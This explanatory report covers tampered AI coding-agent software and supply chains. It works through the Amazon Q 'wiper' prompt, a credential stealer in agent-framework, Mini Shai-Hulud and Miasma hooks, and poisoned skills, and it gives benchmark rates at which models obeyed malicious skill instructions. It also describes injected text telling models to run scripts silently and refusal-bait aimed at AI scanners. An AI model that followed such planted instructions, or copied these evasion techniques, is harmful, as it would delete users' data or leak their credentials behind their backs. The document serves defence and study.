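# Tampered AI agent software and why a patched release may not restore trust

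## What is an AI agent made of, and how does its software reach the people who run it?

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software, called the agent program, that lets it act. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The agent program sends it the user's request, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply calls for (to open a file, run a command or fetch a web page, for example) and sends back the result. It then handles each new reply the same way until one calls for no more tools. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state between turns and plans several steps toward a goal.

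Someone who changes the software around a model can change what the agent does without changing the model. The altered agent still carries its maker's name and acts with its user's permissions. Verifying that a program is the one its maker released is an old problem in software security. Agents make it harder because much of what steers them is plain-language text in files that many people can edit.

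Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, is a good example because its documentation explains which files it reads and when. It runs in a programmer's terminal under their user account, and it can read files, edit them and run commands. Other coding agents have mostly the same parts under other names.

### The parts of a coding agent

The table divides a working installation into nine parts. Its entries on settings follow Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, those on skills follow Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, and those on tool servers follow Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*.

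| Part | What it is in Claude Code | Who can change it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | The trained numbers that make up the model, on the servers of Anthropic or a cloud provider | The company that hosts it | At the next request |
| Agent program | An executable file on the user's machine | Anthropic, through a release; anyone who can write to the user's files | At the next start |
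| Fixed instructions | Anthropic's unpublished system prompt, and instruction files named CLAUDE.md | Anthropic; the user; anyone who can edit the project | At the start of a session |
| Settings and hooks | Text files with permission rules, and with hooks: commands that run automatically at a given event, such as the start of a session | The user, the project's contributors, the organisation's administrators | For most settings at once, even in a running session |
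| Skills | Add-ons of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task | The same people, plug-in authors, and whoever controls the user's Claude account | Usually within the running session |
| MCP servers | Programs that offer tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard | The server's author or operator | When a local server next starts; at once for a remote one |
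| Third-party packages | Other people's libraries and helper programs, such as the search tool ripgrep | Their maintainers | At the next build, installation or upgrade |
| Memory | Session history and notes that outlast a session | The user, the agent itself and, indirectly, the author of any text the agent reads | When a later session loads it |
| Credentials | The sign-in session, and keys and tokens for other services | The user and the services that issue them | At once, until they expire or someone cancels them |

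One settings file belongs to the user and applies in all of that user's projects. Another sits inside the project folder, and once a contributor commits it (saves it to the project's shared history), every colleague who copies the project gets it, including its hooks. Claude Code watches these files and reloads them when they change, so a new hook can reach a session that is already running. Hooks from different files are combined, so an entry at one level does not replace an entry at another, according to Anthropic's reference on hooks. A user who switches off all hooks in a personal file may still find them on, because the project's file takes precedence and can turn them back on.

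Skills can also change what the agent does. A project skill with the same name as one of Claude Code's own commands replaces that command, so a skill called "code-review" runs instead of Anthropic's code review, even though the program itself is unchanged. A skill can list tools that the agent may use without asking for permission during the turn that invokes it. Some skills come from the user's online account, which Claude Code checks for changes about every ten minutes while someone is working. Other ecosystems have fewer barriers to skills from strangers. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, a large open-source agent framework, let anyone publish a skill to its marketplace without a review, a signature or a declaration of what the skill needed, and that an installed skill ran with the agent's full privileges.

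An MCP server may be a process on the user's machine or a service on someone else's. The operator of a remote server can change its behaviour at any time without changing a file on the user's machine. A local server often comes from a registry, a public service from which people install software packages. One of Anthropic's own examples starts a server with a tool that downloads a package from the npm registry and runs it. The example names no version, so a fresh download brings whatever the package's maintainers currently offer as the latest. According to Bhardwaj, an MCP server declares the inputs and outputs of its tools but not what else it may do, so one that advertises file search could also run commands.

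More people can influence an agent's memory than any of its other parts. Chu describes an agent that picks up a hostile document in a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later. The person who wrote it never needs access to the user's machine.

### Where the safety protocol is kept

A safety protocol is the set of checks that limit what an agent may do, such as permission prompts, filters, fixed instructions and logging. In Claude Code, it centres on a list of rules. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that the program, not the model, enforces these rules; instructions to the model affect only what it tries to do. When the model asks to use a tool, the program checks for a matching "deny" rule, then an "ask" rule, which brings up a permission prompt, then an "allow" rule, and applies the first match it finds.

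With this design, a deny rule still stops a forbidden command if hostile text on a web page leads the model to attempt it. But the checks depend on files, and anyone who can write to those files can change the checks. The rules are lines in the settings files. When a user approves a command and ticks "don't ask again", Claude Code adds an allow rule to a file in the project. It records which folders the user trusts in another file in the home directory, next to the sign-in session.

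Anthropic has closed some of the easier routes to tampering. Allow rules from a project's shared file take effect only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them, while deny rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent. A copied project cannot approve its own MCP servers. Since version 2.1.257, a project's settings can no longer put Claude Code into the mode that skips permission prompts. Before that, any settings file could. The same file therefore gives different protection under different versions, so the version is effectively part of the safety protocol.

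Anthropic's current guide to permissions documents the remaining gaps. Scripted runs never show the trust dialog. A "mod", an add-on whose code runs inside Claude Code's own process, can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block, unless the machine has organisation-managed settings or the session uses a team or enterprise sign-in. A company can improve its protection by deploying managed settings, which a user's or a project's files cannot loosen, and by switching on the sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the agent's shell commands. These measures make attacks considerably harder, but both are configuration, which an intruder with administrator rights can edit.

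Chu claims more generally that, in a model that splits an agent into seven layers, a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. That seems right for detection but too pessimistic for prevention. A filter on web pages will not detect a poisoned skill. But a rule against a certain command blocks that command whether it comes from the skill, the memory or a mistake by the model, as long as the rule itself has not been changed.

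### From source code to running program

The agent program begins as source code in a repository, the shared store of a project's files and their history. An intruder who takes over a contributor's account can insert a change there, where reviewers have a chance of seeing it. An automated system called a build pipeline then fetches the source code and third-party packages and turns them into a published release. A change can also enter through one of those packages, the pipeline's scripts or the machine that runs them. In the last two cases, the repository will look clean.

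The pipeline then uploads the file to a registry or a download server, traditionally using a publish token, a secret that lets its holder upload new versions of a package. Someone who steals the token can bypass the repository and pipeline and upload their own file under the real package's name. Datadog Security Labs points out that most such tokens are not limited to one upload of one package, so a single leak can do a lot of damage.

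The newer arrangement, which registries call trusted publishing, replaces the stored secret with a short-lived login token that a build job receives while it runs. *Stop rotating npm tokens. Delete them*, by the software company Optimism, describes the exchange. The build service gives the job a signed statement naming the workflow, the job and the source branch. The registry checks this statement against what the package's owner configured beforehand and, if they match, returns a token for that package only. The job uploads the release and discards the token. On PyPI, the main registry for the Python language, the token expires within 15 minutes.

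The registries' own pages disagree somewhat about how much protection this gives. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes the new credentials as impossible to steal or reuse. PyPI's more careful account, that a leaked token still works but only briefly, is more convincing. npm also continues to accept ordinary tokens alongside the new method. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that each package could previously have only one configuration, so some projects kept a long-lived token for the releases it did not cover. The September 2026 update removed that limit. It also made npm finish a malware scan before a maintainer can approve a staged release, which is one that waits for approval before publication.

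The release goes from the registry or server to users by several routes. Anthropic's *Advanced setup* lists its own installer, the package managers Homebrew and WinGet, three kinds of Linux repository, and npm, which delivers the same executable as the installer. Someone could swap the file or alter the script that installs it on any of these routes. When installed with Anthropic's own installer, Claude Code checks for a new version at startup and periodically afterwards, and installs it in the background. With most of the other routes, users have to upgrade it themselves. Automatic updating would spread a tampered release as quickly as it spreads a repair. A slower "stable" channel, typically about a week behind, gives other people time to run into a bad release first, but it also delays ordinary fixes by about a week.

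Even after an update completes, a different version may run. A session already open keeps the old code until the user restarts it. On macOS and Linux, a small link called a launcher points to the current version. If a user replaces the launcher with a script, updates now leave the script in place, and the script determines which version starts. Anthropic offers this for people who manage their own versions, but an intruder who can write to the home directory could replace the launcher in the same way.

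### Hashes, signatures, tags and pins

Several of the defences along this path rely on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 64 hexadecimal digits for an input of any length. The same input always gives the same digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different inputs share them. The result for "hello" begins 2cf24dba5fb0a30e, while the result for "Hello" begins 185f8db32271fe25. Changing a single character in a large program likewise produces a hash with no visible relation to the original.

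A hash helps only if the person checking it got it from somewhere the intruder could not reach. go-tool-base's *Secure Releases*, the documentation of a small software project, notes that someone who can replace the program on a download site can also replace the list of hashes beside it. A digital signature addresses this problem because the maker computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes.

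For each Claude Code release since version 2.1.89, Anthropic signs a list of the program's hashes for every platform, so one valid signature covers all of them. But the public key is on the same download server as the program, so a user who fetches both and checks nothing else has little protection against an intruder who controls that server. Comparing the key's fingerprint with the one in the documentation helps because the documentation is on a different host. Later links in the chain need other tools, such as provenance records and remote attestation. Provenance records are signed statements of which build system made a file and from which source. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed report of the code a distant machine loaded.

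A version tag is a label that points to a particular state of the source code. In git, the system most projects use, anyone with sufficient rights can move a tag to a different state without changing its name. Release channels such as "latest" and "stable" are labels meant to move. A build script that fetches code by tag therefore gets whatever the tag points to that day. Pinning to a hash removes the ambiguity by specifying the fingerprint of the exact content required, and a file with any other fingerprint fails the check. Bhardwaj mentions a tool, MCPShield, that does this for the configurations of MCP servers. A pin guarantees only that the content is unchanged, so if the pinned file was bad to begin with, the script keeps using it instead of the repaired version until somebody edits the pin.

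### Tampering, takeover and plain error

Tampering is an unauthorised change to an agent's code, configuration, model file or instructions. Takeover means an outsider directs a legitimate agent, which keeps its name, credentials and permissions. The two often occur together, but either can happen alone. For example, a tampered package might copy the user's passwords without ever influencing the agent, and a hostile web page might take over an agent for one session without altering a file.

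Agents also make mistakes without any tampering. If Claude Code deletes a folder that its user wanted to keep, a hidden hook may have run the deletion, the model may have followed an instruction in a downloaded file's comment, or it may have misread the user's request. The result looks the same to the user in each case, but the remedies differ. Removing the hook fixes the first problem, while reinstalling Claude Code doesn't stop the model from misreading requests. As a guard against model error, Claude Code asks for confirmation before deleting the entire home directory, even in the mode that skips permission prompts.

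Reinstalling an agent doesn't remove everything an intruder may have changed. Anthropic's removal instructions list deleting the program and deleting its settings, permissions, MCP configurations and session history as separate steps. A skill that comes from the user's online account returns at the next sync if the user deletes only the local copy. A repaired release replaces the agent program and the packages inside it, but most of the other components in the table stay as the intruder left them.

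## How do attackers get changed code into an official release?

An intruder can add code to an official release at the source repository, during the build or at the registry, and each route leaves different evidence.

If attackers change the source code, the change stays in the project's history, where anyone can find it, though often nobody looks until after the release. If they tamper with the build, they leave no trace in the repository, and the release still comes from the official pipeline, as happened with TanStack, a family of libraries for web developers. If they upload a package straight to the registry, neither the repository nor the pipeline has any record of the change, and the best clue is a published version with no matching version in the source.

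### Amazon Q Developer: a change to the source

In July 2025, an outsider got destructive instructions into version 1.84.0 of the extension that adds Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's configuration for CodeBuild, Amazon's service for building software, contained a GitHub token with too broad a scope. A job that just fetches and compiles source code only needs to read the repository, but this token also allowed writing to it. The intruder used it to commit malicious code, which the next release included automatically.

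SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) relays the outsider's account, reported by the news site 404 Media, of how they got the token. The outsider said they submitted a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can send to a public project, on 13 July and then received administrator credentials. The altered release reportedly followed on 17 July. AWS's bulletin, published on 23 July and updated on 25 July, confirms the token but gives neither date. Many projects automatically build each proposed change to test it, and if the build job holds a powerful token, code in the proposal may be able to read that token. This would fit the outsider's account, but AWS does not describe this step.

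The inserted code ran Amazon's own agent with plain English instructions to return the computer to a nearly new state, delete the user's files and cloud resources, and keep going until it had finished. The intruder didn't have to write a program to find and erase these things, because the agent could already run shell commands and Amazon's cloud tools. A scanner that looks for known malicious code would also have had little to detect, because the instructions were in English.

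A syntax error stopped the code from running. The intruder told 404 Media that they broke it on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. AWS confirms the error, but the intruder is the only source for the motive. Deliberate or not, the error protected users, because the code had already passed whatever checks Amazon applied before a release. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but that figure covers its whole time on the marketplace and doesn't show how many people received version 1.84.0.

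AWS at first played the incident down. On the evening of 23 July, according to SC Media, it said that someone had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification". By 25 July, the bulletin stated that customers had received the code. Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. AWS also warned that the code remained in existing installations and asked people to update forks, which are separate versions that others had made from the same source and that Amazon can't update itself.

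### agent-framework: an upload that bypassed source and build

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its main Python package, agent-framework, contains little code of its own and mostly installs other packages. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. The package gets about 192,000 downloads a month, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026), an analysis by the software security company SafeDep.

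The timeline below combines times from SafeDep and two other accounts. Read (2026) wrote *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* for the cloud security company Wiz. Cornelißen's *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026) relays the findings of several security companies, including StepSecurity's times for PyPI's response.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 18:25 | Microsoft publishes the genuine version 1.26.0 |
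| 17 November, 20:35 | The attacker publishes 1.26.1 |
| 20:57 | SafeDep flags 1.26.1 as malicious |
| 21:06 | PyPI quarantines 1.26.1 |
| 21:08 | The attacker publishes 1.26.2 |
| 21:12 | SafeDep flags 1.26.2 |
| 21:16 | PyPI quarantines 1.26.2 |

According to these times, version 1.26.1 was available for 31 minutes and version 1.26.2 for eight. PyPI responded quickly, but quarantining a file did not revoke the attacker's permission to upload another, and the replacement appeared two minutes later.

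There is good evidence that the attacker bypassed both the repository and the build. Read found no tag or release for 1.26.1 in Microsoft's repository and no malicious code on its main branch. Microsoft normally publishes a wheel (a ready-to-install archive) with a source archive and a matching version of agent-framework-core, the package that contains most of the framework's code. Version 1.26.1 came only as a wheel and still required version 1.26.0 of the core. According to Cornelißen, Aikido, another security company, found signs that someone had unpacked the genuine wheel, edited it by hand and uploaded it again. A more careful attacker could have added a source archive, but faking the missing tag would have required access to the repository.

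Keeping the genuine core also helped the attack go unnoticed. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that applications kept working normally. Users therefore had no failure to investigate.

Anyone whose systems looked for a new version during those 41 minutes was at risk. A project that specifies "version 1.26 or later" gets the newest version that fits. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, automated builds were the worst affected, because a fresh installation in that window ran the stealer with whatever access the build job had. Projects that had pinned an exact version of agent-framework, or kept a list of exact versions and hashes, received neither release.

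### Code that runs at installation or startup

A malicious package does nothing until a program runs its code. Some package formats allow code to run during installation. npm has long let packages declare install scripts, and a Python source archive can run code while pip, Python's standard installer, builds it. But pip only unpacks a wheel, Python's prebuilt package format, so the attacker used a startup file instead.

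Each time Python starts, it reads the ".pth" files in its installed-packages folder. These files mainly tell Python where else to look for code, but Python also runs any line in them that begins with "import". Version 1.26.1 included a 28-byte ".pth" file with one such line. That line loaded a module from the package, and the module launched a credential stealer.

The user's program therefore did not have to use Agent Framework. A test run, a code editor's helper process or another pip command could start the stealer if it used the same Python environment. According to SafeDep, the stealer split off into a separate process, so the original program continued without a noticeable delay. Its file and function names imitated ordinary telemetry, the usage data that many programs send to their makers. Cornelißen notes that attackers had used the same technique a month earlier in a release of LiteLLM,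 a library that connects programs to many models.

A startup file also makes the infection awkward to investigate. According to KBY Technologies, the security company JFrog found that uninstalling the package with pip starts Python, which runs the stealer again. Even asking pip for details of the package does this. StepSecurity advises searching the disk with tools that don't use Python, according to Cornelißen. Deleting the startup file does not stop a copy of the stealer that is already running.

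According to Read, the stealer searched environment variables, the named values that programs receive when they start, and took those with words such as "token", "secret" or "OpenAI" in their names. It looked for the same kind of values in up to 300 other running processes and copied up to 60 credential files. On machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, it also requested managed-identity tokens for 12 services. Azure issues these tokens on request to code on the machine, so that programs need no stored password. The stealer sent everything to an address at webhook.site, a public service for inspecting test messages.

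Version 1.26.2 contained the same stealer with several additions. The attacker moved the trigger to files with new names and restored the file they had altered in 1.26.1, so a search for the old names would miss the new version. The stealer copied up to 80 files and looked in folders specific to GitHub's build machines.

The most important addition was a request for identity tokens from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. These tokens are the same kind of signed statement that trusted publishing uses in place of a stored publish token. If a company's Azure account trusts a build job, anyone who holds that job's identity token can exchange it for access to Azure. Short-lived credentials offer little protection against malicious code inside the job, because that code can request new ones just as the job does.

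The number of victims was probably small. Read confirmed the attacker's address captured at most 50 requests, and one machine may account for several, since the stealer could run at every Python start. But one request could contain working keys to a company's cloud account, code and packages. KBY Technologies reports that JFrog judged the request for Azure DevOps tokens to be malformed and said it would have failed, although the build job's own access token could still leak through environment variables. According to Cornelißen, stolen Azure tokens stay valid for up to 24 hours, and deleting the trust relationship behind a token does not cancel those Azure has already issued.

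### The new maintainer account

SafeDep found that PyPI listed two maintainers for agent-framework, "microsoft" and "vibiret". The "vibiret" account had joined PyPI on 17 November, the day of the attack. It could also publish to five related projects, and it still had access to all six on 18 November. PyPI does not show who uploaded a file. It is reasonable to infer from the joining date that "vibiret" was used to upload the changed code, but only PyPI's upload log could confirm this.

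The account suggests more than the theft of a publish token, because a publish token on PyPI can't add a maintainer. Only someone with an owner's rights can do that, so the attacker probably controlled such an account or persuaded its holder to send an invitation. A stolen token seems to have been enough for the May 2026 attack on durabletask, another Microsoft package, though SafeDep does not link that attack to this one. An owner can cancel a stolen token, but an account with publishing rights can create new tokens, so the owner has to remove the account as well.

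The new account's access to the related projects also made the obvious remedy, going back to version 1.26.0, less safe. That version requires exactly version 1.26.0 of agent-framework-core, along with a set of optional packages. It accepts any release below 2.0 of the optional packages for OpenAI, Purview, Redis and tools, and the new account could publish to all four. If the account had uploaded a malicious release of the OpenAI package, for example, a fresh installation of the clean version 1.26.0 would have included it. SafeDep found no release of these packages after 12 November, so no such attack took place.

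Checking for a provenance record would not have exposed the malicious versions, because the genuine version 1.26.0 also lacked one. As SafeDep notes, users had no cryptographic way to distinguish Microsoft's uploads from the attacker's. They could have compared the package with the repository and noticed the missing tag, but installers don't normally do this.

In its first public comment, which KBY Technologies quotes from the news site The Register, Microsoft said it had made some repositories private while it investigated malicious content. It gave a fuller statement on 25 November. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, confirms that someone uploaded both versions without authorisation, that the malicious code was in the packages, not the repository, and that the attack did not affect the framework's other Python packages. He refers readers to PyPI's advisory,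 PYSEC-2026-4388, for technical details. He does not explain how the attacker got access, mention the new account or say whether anyone has removed it. The repository was still closed, and on 1 December Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that Microsoft had announced no date for reopening it.

Taylor advises unaffected users to pin agent-framework to version 1.26.0 or to pin the exact sub-packages they need. The second option is safer because pinning only the metapackage leaves the four version ranges open, and users can't rule out a malicious release in one of them until Microsoft or PyPI confirms that the account has lost its access. A file that lists the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, prevents installs from pulling in such a release.

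### Which attack was a takeover?

The Amazon Q attack was an attempted takeover of a legitimate agent. The intruder tampered with the extension so that the agent would use its ability to plan and run commands to delete files under Amazon's name and with the user's permissions.

The attacker tampered with the agent framework to steal credentials. The agents people had built with it kept working for their owners, and the attacker gave them no instructions. The same credential-stealing code would have worked in any popular Python package, but a package for building agents was likely to run on machines with valuable cloud and model credentials. The thief could later use those credentials to take over an agent, for instance by rewriting its instructions through a stolen cloud account, but none of the published analyses reports that this happened.

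The two attacks also call for different defences. Amazon's agent would have had to run commands to delete anything, so a permission prompt or a deny rule might have stopped it, unless the inserted code had started the agent with those checks turned off. Itay Ravia of Aim Security suggested to SC Media that editors should have a guardrail that detects malicious prompts even when an extension is compromised. This could work if the guardrail is separate from the extension, because anyone who can change the extension's code can also remove a guardrail inside it.

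Permission rules in an agent program would not have stopped the agent-framework stealer, which ran as an ordinary process without going through the agent's tools. Limiting which credentials a build job can access and which addresses it can contact would have helped more. The clean-up is also harder than it was for Amazon's customers, who could simply update the extension because the malicious code had never run. For anyone who installed agent-framework 1.26.1 or 1.26.2, Taylor recommends replacing every credential the environment could access and rebuilding the environment from a clean image. He warns against downgrading in place and notes that copies may survive in caches, container images and internal mirrors after PyPI has removed the originals.

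## How can settings, skills and tool definitions take over an agent whose code is intact?

Some of the text files that a coding agent reads work as code. A hook runs a command, an MCP server definition starts another program, and the plain-language instructions in skills and project rules can lead the model to call any tool the agent has. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* argues that a settings file that runs a command is executable code and that almost nobody reviews such files.

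A hash check on the agent program can't detect a malicious hook. The program is unchanged from its maker's release, so its hash matches and its signature is valid. It is also working as intended, because running hooks is one of its functions.

Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) says attackers like these files because developers trust them, editors run them automatically, and models treat them as authoritative. Any one file is less likely to have all three properties than the files as a group. A session-start hook runs before the model has produced anything. A rules file has no effect unless the model follows it, and any command the model then requests still has to pass the permission rules. A model that is good at recognising hostile instructions therefore gives some protection against a malicious rules file, but none against a malicious hook.

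### The hooks that Mini Shai-Hulud left behind

Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which moved through npm packages in the spring of 2026. Several security companies attribute it to the criminal group TeamPCP. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files*, a wave at the end of April infected four packages that programmers use with SAP's business software. The worm then wrote three files into every repository that the victim's GitHub account could reach, on up to 50 branches per repository. The first file defined a task that Visual Studio Code (VS Code) runs when someone opens the folder. The second was a Claude Code settings file with a hook that ran a script at the start of a session, and the third was that script.

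OpenSourceMalware traces the VS Code trick to a campaign linked to North Korea that had used it since late 2025 and appeared in more than 1,900 public repositories. TeamPCP added an equivalent trick for a coding agent.

A larger wave followed on 19 May, when an attacker used a stolen npm account to publish malicious versions of about 323 packages. Carlsen-Phelan (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, calls this the first supply-chain attack to persist through agent sessions, although the April wave had already planted the same kind of hook. Installing one of these packages ran a credential stealer that read more than 80 environment variables and 130 file paths, then added the hook and the editor task to the project. When the developer next opened that project, either one could run the stealer again. The stealer would also search the disk for other projects to infect, so one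 bad dependency could spread to every project on the machine.

By July, Tenable had found a module that instead searched the user's home directory for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex, Cursor and several other tools. Where it found a list of hooks, it added its own to the end, so the developer's setup kept working. For tools that read instruction files, it added text asking the model to run the same script and not to mention it. Tenable reports no test of how often models complied.

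The malware also interfered with AI tools that scan packages. A long comment around the payload contained requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, apparently so that a model would refuse to read any further. Tenable sensibly advises treating such a refusal as a warning sign, because a scanner that counts a refusal as "nothing found" would pass the file.

### Why uninstalling and reinstalling leave the hook in place

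If a developer learns that one of these packages was malicious and uninstalls it, npm deletes the package's own files. But the hook is an entry in a settings file, and the script it runs is in another folder. npm didn't put either of them there, so it doesn't remove them.

The developer then reinstalls Claude Code and gets a new, genuine executable. Reinstalling leaves the settings in place, which is normally what people want. When the next session starts, the new program reads the old settings and runs the hook. Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* lists surviving a reinstallation among the technique's main features.

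If the developer has replaced their passwords and tokens in the meantime, the stealer now collects the new ones. The developer therefore has to remove the hook before changing the credentials. Removing it may not be enough, because Carlsen-Phelan also found two background services, one that fetched signed commands from GitHub and another that kept checking whether stolen tokens still worked. Phoenix Security warns that cleaning up in the wrong order can destroy evidence and cause data loss.

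Shared repositories are harder to clean. Miasma, a later version of the worm, planted its files on every branch it could write to, and many maintainers cleaned only the main one. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* describes a second scan, on 11 June, of 123 repositories that the company had listed as infected on 5 June. Of these, 86 still contained the malicious script, 21 were clean, and 16 had been deleted, disabled or made private. The maintainers of one project, metersphere/helm-chart, had removed the files from the default branch on 8 June, but three other branches still had the script. SafeDep counted 665 infected branches in total, including those in newly discovered repositories.

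The worm rebuilt its script for each victim, so searching for a known bad hash wouldn't have found every copy. SafeDep saw about 38 different file sizes. The small files that started the script hardly changed, so they were better to search for.

### Miasma's commit to Azure/durabletask

Miasma appeared after TeamPCP published the Mini Shai-Hulud toolkit in May, so other people could also have been running it. In early June, Miasma began writing directly to GitHub repositories, without using a package. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) records the same commit landing in five of one maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds.

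On 5 June, the worm's files turned up in Azure/durabletask, the repository of a Microsoft framework for long-running workflows. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, found that the commit added five files and changed no source code, although its message described a code change. The commit was dated March 2020 and carried a marker that stops GitHub from running automated tests.

One of the five files was a 4.6-megabyte credential stealer. The other four were there to start it:

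- The settings for Claude Code and Gemini CLI each contained a hook that ran the stealer at the start of a session.
- A project rule for Cursor, which applied to every file, presented running the script as a normal part of setting up the project. It worked only if the model followed it.
- A task for VS Code ran the script when someone opened the folder, with no agent involved.

Opening the cloned repository in one of these tools put a developer at risk. Cloning alone was harmless, because it only copies files.

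Later that day, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. SafeDep names two of them as infected, Azure/durabletask and a sample project about fine-tuning models. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes all 73 as compromised, but the evidence doesn't establish that. GitHub also disabled documentation for Windows drivers, which suggests the shutdown was a precaution. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Hacked To Deliver Malware To Claude and Gemini Users*, Microsoft said it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated and had restored some of them after a review. One of the disabled repositories contained the standard tool for deploying Azure Functions from GitHub, so automated deployments that used it stopped working.

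### Did the June compromise follow from the May theft?

Someone had already uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask's Python package to PyPI within 35 minutes on 19 May. *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that the package was downloaded more than 400,000 times a month. The added code ran when a program imported the package, and only on Linux. It took cloud credentials, searched password managers and copied the settings of AI tools, including Cursor's list of MCP servers. Less than two hours after the first upload, Microsoft confirmed that the three versions had been withdrawn.

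The project kept a long-lived PyPI publish token among its GitHub secrets. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* (2026) found no tags or release runs for the three versions and concluded that the attacker had uploaded them directly with that token.

The stolen publish token alone would not have allowed the June commit, because it doesn't grant write access to a GitHub repository. The June commit also went to a different repository (Azure/durabletask) from the one the Python package comes from (microsoft/durabletask-python).

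The GitHub account through which the attacker reached the token is a better candidate. VPNCentral's *Microsoft DurableTask Python Package Hit by TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that, according to the security company Wiz, a compromised GitHub account had access to a repository whose secrets included the token. Kurmi says that the June commit came from the same contributor's account and offers three explanations. The stolen credentials may never have been fully replaced, the worm may have infected the contributor again, or the attacker may have used someone else's token and put the contributor's name on the commit.

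The last explanation deserves more weight than it has received. Git lets anyone making a commit enter any author name. SafeDep catalogued 808 commits that introduced Miasma's script, and all but three used the real maintainer's name and email address. A familiar name on the durabletask commit is therefore weak evidence about whose token was used to make it. Kurmi also points out that GitHub blocked the contributor's personal fork of another Microsoft repository. But GitHub blocked the original repository in the same second, so it may have blocked the fork along with it.

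OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* calls the June incident a re-compromise and says it is plausible that the attackers never fully lost the credentials they held in May, though it acknowledges that its evidence linking the takedown to the worm is circumstantial. Both attacks most likely resulted from the same loss of GitHub access, with the publish token among the things stolen, but this is an inference. GitHub's logs would show which token made the commit, as they did for another Miasma victim, whose old login token still worked after his clean-up.

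### How an approved skill can change

A skill can influence an agent without a hook. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that at the start of a session the agent receives only each skill's name, location and short description. It reads the full instructions later, if the skill seems relevant to a task. The agent therefore reads whatever text is in the file at that moment, which may differ from what the user read before installing the skill.

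Suppose a user reads a skill for making presentations, finds nothing wrong and installs it. The skill's author, or anyone who takes over the author's account, could later publish a new version under the same name with an added instruction to back up each finished file to an outside server. A program running with the user's permissions could add the same instruction to the local copy. The skill would still make presentations, so the user would have no obvious reason to read it again.

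An attacker can also copy a popular skill and try to get agents to choose the copy. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested this with 100 skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. They gave four models pairs of skills that did the same thing, one with a reworded description, and the models chose the reworded version in 77.6% of trials. In another test, they added about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) to a skill to raise its search ranking. The skill reached the top ten in 80% of cases, but it competed with only about 20 others, so random placement would have put it there about half the time.

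A skill can also affect an agent after the user stops using it. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a skill called "project-init" on ClawHub whose setup script added a hook to Claude Code's settings. From then on, every session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never invoked the skill again.

### How often do models obey a malicious skill?

Schmotz and colleagues built a benchmark called Skill-Inject by adding malicious instructions to 23 skills and pairing them with ordinary tasks, for a total of 202 test cases. In 76 cases, the instruction was plainly harmful, such as one to delete the whole file system or encrypt the user's documents for ransom. In the other 126, it was harmful only in some circumstances. For instance, uploading a backup to an outside server is fine if the company has approved that server. The researchers ran models from Anthropic,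 OpenAI and Google in each company's own coding agent.

The table shows how often a single attempt with a plainly harmful instruction worked, and how many of these instructions worked at least once when the researchers varied the skill, the task and the instruction's position in the file.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
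| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |

The two columns use different sets of instructions, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of what repetition adds. All of these models have since had successors, so the percentages aren't estimates for current models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, resisted single attempts best, so resistance did not simply increase with capability.

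The context-dependent instructions succeeded more often. Without any guidance on what was allowed, the agents carried out between 41% (Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of them. Arguably, not all of these were failures, since some of the requests would have been legitimate in a real company. Adding a policy that forbade the action made the test clearer and generally lowered the rate, but no family of models became reliable.

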